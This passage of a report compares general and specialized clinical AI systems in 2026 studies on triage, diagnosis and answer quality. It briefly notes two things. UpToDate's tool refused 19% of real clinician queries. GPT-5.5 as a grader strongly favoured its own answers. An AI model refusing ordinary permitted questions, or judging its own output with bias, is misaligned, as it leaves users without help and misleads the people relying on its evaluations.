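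Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education in Boston, uses both specialized and general systems. He uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. He regards OpenEvidence as a reference work, and says nobody expects one to change patient outcomes by itself. That view is reasonable for checking a dose, but less so for a company whose chief executive, Nadler, told Sequoia Capital, based on letters from doctors, that its product has already saved lives.

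Rodman also lists an affiliation with Google Research, and he co-led a clinic study of its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, without medical fine-tuning. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded reviewers rated its diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as those of the clinic's staff, but found the staff's treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

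Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether it improved anyone's health. Staff had also already ruled out emergencies, where a chatbot's mistake could do the most harm.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of ChatGPT Health's triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. The test began two days after the product's launch and included emergencies. The researchers wrote 30 cases, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another with findings such as test results. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex to make 16 variants of each version, or 960 prompts in all. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within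 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers in advance.

In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also sent people to a doctor unnecessarily in 64.8% of responses to cases suitable for home care. The emergencies covered only two conditions, worsening asthma and ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the system did not underestimate the urgency in any of 128 responses.

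According to Medical Economics, OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product, which is built for conversations with follow-up questions. The prompt had told ChatGPT Health to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

There is some support for OpenAI's objection in a replication by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the original cases, without the 16 variations, to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each case as a patient might describe it, and let the models answer either by choosing a letter or in their own words. The rate of underestimated emergencies changed a great deal:

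| Wording of the case | Answer by letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | 20.8% | 50.0% |

With the patient-style wording, every free-text answer counted as an error advised seeing a doctor within 48 hours. These answers typically recommended being seen the same day, and often advised going straight to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high blood sugar reading. A clinician who reviewed two of the answers considered both safe and disagreed that the asthma case clearly needed the emergency department.

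The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail real patients. But the replication doesn't show that the product is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to it and tested six other models instead of the one it ran on, a small version of GPT-5. They could not check one of the more worrying results, about a banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line. For one patient who described thoughts of an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only his symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal test results.

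A real conversation may not make the advice safer, either. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study, in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information. Some left out important details or misunderstood the reply. In *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*, John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health, said he wants a controlled trial to establish that the benefits outweigh the harms before a company releases a tool like this.

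## What the head-to-head studies of 2026 found

In the summer of 2026, three studies compared general frontier models directly with specialized clinical tools. All three scored the systems' answers, not patients' health. The general models did better in the first study, and the clinical tools did better in the other two.

### The NYU study

Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues, at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, published the first study in Nature Medicine on 12 June. They compared three general models with OpenEvidence and with UpToDate Expert AI, a tool from the publisher of a medical reference work. Each system answered 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench prompts and 100 queries that clinicians had sent to NYU's private version of GPT while caring for patients. The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized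 clinical AI in some assessments*, and the rest from the journal's *Peer Review File* for the paper:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. The gap on HealthBench was much wider, but those scores can't be compared with OpenAI's own because the team used only single-message conversations and a different grader.

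Twelve physicians graded the answers to the real queries without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians graded each answer, giving it one to four points each for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. All 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with ordinary search results, scored 3.27, slightly higher than either clinical tool. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts, but UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries.

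The physicians agreed much more about the overall ranking than about individual answers. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement on individual answers was only 0.10 to 0.20, although the scores they gave were rarely more than a point apart.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The graders' written comments on low-scoring answers suggest that content was a weakness too. They described OpenEvidence's answers as clinically incomplete 15 times, disorganized 13 times, and missing safety-critical information 12 times. These counts are rough because comments were optional.

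### Objections to the NYU study

The version the team submitted in December 2025 had no physician graders and no real queries. GPT-4.1 alone graded the HealthBench answers. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the test, the grader and one of the top-scoring models. Another thought OpenAI had very likely used inside knowledge of HealthBench to develop its later models.

In response, the team added the real queries and replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same general models being tested. The first reviewer was still unhappy and wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The final paper uses the physicians' grades as its main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary evidence.

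The scores do fit the suspicion that HealthBench favours OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 led Gemini by 8.7 points on HealthBench but trailed it on both other tests. Favouritism towards OpenAI can't explain why Claude, an Anthropic model, scored 14.4 points higher than OpenEvidence, though. A more general bias might. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, said that language models used as graders "tend to reward family resemblance", as Palmer (2026) reported in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

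OpenEvidence objected mainly that the general models may have seen the test questions during training, a problem known as contamination. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes this as part of a wider complaint that the benchmarks were unreliable. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on test answers. By September, however, the company had a model with a perfect MedQA score, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

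Contamination can't explain the result on the 100 real queries, because they had never been public. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, OpenEvidence called the data contaminated partly because NYU had not released those queries. Keeping them private does, however, stop outsiders from checking whether the team chose a fair sample.

The test conditions were also unequal. The team reached the general models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions automatically. Neither clinical tool offered an API, so the researchers typed each question into a browser, and a browser product may have hidden instructions or length limits. The clinical tools' answers to MedQA and HealthBench dated from September to November 2025, while the general models were the versions available in February 2026. The team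 tested every system on the real queries in February, but even those results were four months old when they appeared. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad called the paper already obsolete.

OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It said they had asked to use its API to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence sent Nature Medicine's editors a letter demanding a retraction and a public apology. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal required. Nature Medicine does not appear to have announced a decision.

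The team submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, but OpenEvidence has not said when it refused the request, so it is unclear which came first. NYU does have an interest in hospitals building their own models, which the paper recommends. Blinding would have kept that interest from affecting the physicians' grades, but it could still have affected the choice of queries.

This study gives Singhal's strategy its best support, because general models beat two widely used clinical tools on questions from real doctors. It gives less support to OpenAI's health training, because Gemini scored higher than GPT-5.2 on those questions and Claude scored almost the same.

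### A second comparison, with OpenEvidence's queries

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison. Less than two weeks later, the group published *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenEvidence against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 queries that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June.

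The 149 physician graders each received questions from their own specialty. A cardiologist, for instance, would see two answers to a cardiology question, without the systems' names, and judge which was better or whether they were about equal.

Feng and colleagues summarized the results as a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ number of comparisons

For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons, rated it less accurate in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the remaining 40.3%. The win difference is 45.0 − 14.7 = 30.3 percentage points. A system's overall win difference is its average against the three others, so zero means it won as often as it lost.

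OpenEvidence had a positive win difference on every criterion, in percentage points:

| Criterion | OpenEvidence queries, text only | OpenEvidence queries, with citations | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 | 14.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 46.2 | 24.7 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 59.3 | 27.6 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 | 18.8 |
| Ease of verification | 26.2 | 59.7 | 25.3 |

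The first column is the study's main result. Those physicians saw the answers without citations, because citation style can reveal which system wrote an answer. The missing citations make their ratings of source quality hard to interpret, but don't affect their ratings of accuracy in the same way. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians called "much better", the accuracy margin fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points, so many of the wins were slight.

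Longer answers tended to do better. OpenEvidence's accuracy margin was 35.9 points when its answer was longer and 17.2 points when it was shorter, so length can't account for its whole lead. Length may account for much of GPT-5.5's poor results. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its accuracy margin was −23.2 points in those cases but +2.1 when it wrote the longer one.

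OpenEvidence suggested the study, supplied the queries, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of those who did already had OpenEvidence accounts. These account holders favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 points among the others.

None of the authors worked for the company, and they fixed the statistical plan in advance. They also released the questions, answers and ratings, which makes their work easier to check than NYU's. The results may still be biased, because the study tested the product on questions its own users chose to ask it. The study also left out follow-up questions and tasks such as summarizing or writing notes, for which a doctor might prefer a general model.

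The result is awkward for Singhal because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came last on all five criteria in the main analysis. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customization for its users, which OpenAI could also provide. They don't conclude that general models are unsuited to the work.

### NOHARM and severe errors

The third study looked at what might happen if a doctor followed an AI system's advice exactly. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *First, do NOHARM* and published a much expanded version in July 2026. They started with 100 cases based on messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists for advice. Each case also had ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

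In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving it more slowly and with extra medication, which could expose her to another severe reaction.

For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Language models then matched each system's answer to the list.

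The overall score combines precision, which falls when a system recommends inappropriate actions, and recall, which falls when it leaves out appropriate ones. An omission with potentially severe consequences counts 24 times as much as a mild one. If a case has one vital action and six minor ones, the total weight is 24 + 6 = 30. An answer with only the vital action would have a recall of 24/30, or 80%, while one with only the six minor actions would have 6/30, or 20%.

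The four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, had the lowest rates of potentially severe errors, at 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, according to Palmer. The 20 general and medically adapted models in the main analysis had rates of 8.9% to 24.6%. Most of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Fortune (2026) reported that Doximity's tool came first in a test that also included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. But the differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant, so the test doesn't show which of them is safest.

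The clinical tools won even though the grader could have been biased towards general models, which had suggested the actions and then did the matching. Several of the researchers also had consulting ties to Google, which would give them little reason to favour the clinical tools.

There are better reasons to be cautious about the size of the lead. The grader often counted an action as missing if an answer only implied it, which favors systems that spell everything out. When the team asked for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, though the tools stayed ahead. Wu and colleagues think the tools already contain instructions that steer them towards suitable medical advice. Part of the tools' advantage may therefore come from a good prompt.

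The clinical tools also did worse when the researchers typed in the 100 original cases by hand. For every product with both kinds of result, the manual score was lower than the API score. The manual tests ran in April and May and the API tests in May and June, so the products may have changed in between. According to Palmer, the researchers had also shared the manual results with the companies, which could have used them to improve their products. The team found no sign that any system had memorized the public cases, but its check would not detect whether a company had made its answers more thorough in general.

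NOHARM is evidence against the idea that a general model with its ordinary settings is already the safest adviser, but it also contains some evidence in Singhal's favour. In a randomized part of the study, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI than with conventional resources, whether they had to use GPT-5.4 or could choose any tool. They often ignored GPT-5.4's good suggestions, and many AI systems working alone scored higher than the physicians using AI. Of the physicians free to choose, none used Doximity's tool, even though it had the best score.

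### Why the studies disagree

The NYU queries came from clinicians who had chosen to use a general model, and Feng's came from clinicians who had chosen OpenEvidence. Doctors may ask the two kinds of tool different questions, as Rodman, a co-author of NOHARM, does. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's queries were short and OpenEvidence's far longer. But the 20 sample queries that Feng and colleagues published are each a sentence or less, such as "What size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass?", so length may not be the main difference.

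The source of the queries can't be the whole explanation either, because both teams also used HealthBench questions. On these questions, OpenEvidence did much worse than every general model in the NYU study. In Feng's study, it beat every general model overall, though by less than on its own queries. The clinical tools also led on NOHARM, whose cases came from neither group of users.

On HealthBench, the NYU team used AI graders and fixed rubrics, while Feng's physicians compared answers directly. Feng and colleagues also had general models judge the same pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and even a panel of three models produced rankings almost unrelated to the physicians'. But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. Bias in AI judges is therefore unlikely to have turned an OpenEvidence win into a heavy defeat at NYU unless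 the rubrics or the older version of the product also contributed.

Both teams had blinded physicians grade the answers to real queries, but on different criteria. NYU's graders scored clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point. Feng's graders instead scored source quality and ease of verification, which suit a product built around references. Ghassemi told Spichak that NYU's approach would favour general models because they are more fluent. The criteria can't fully explain the results, since both teams also asked about accuracy and completeness. Feng's graders were specialists in the subject of each question, but there is no sign that NYU matched its 12 physicians to questions this way. A specialist may notice mistakes that another doctor would miss.

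Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies. It scored well above OpenEvidence in February and did worse than it in June. OpenEvidence may have improved in those four months, or its API, which Feng's team used, may give better answers than the browser version. If the API is better, NYU underestimated what the system can do, but Feng's study and NOHARM may overestimate the quality of the answers doctors see.

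None of the studies can separate the effects of medical training from those of retrieval or product design. The makers of the clinical tools don't disclose enough about how the tools work, and the general models in the NYU and Feng studies could search the web, so both sides used retrieval. OpenEvidence's lead in Feng's study might come from a better library, medical training, more suitable instructions or all of these.

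The source of the lead matters for Singhal's view. If it comes mainly from the library and instructions, OpenAI can add both to a general model, as it has done with ChatGPT for Clinicians. If it comes from training on carefully chosen medical literature, Nadler has a stronger case for separate models. None of the three studies included ChatGPT for Clinicians in its main comparisons. Nadler says OpenEvidence will grant researchers access to its API only case by case.
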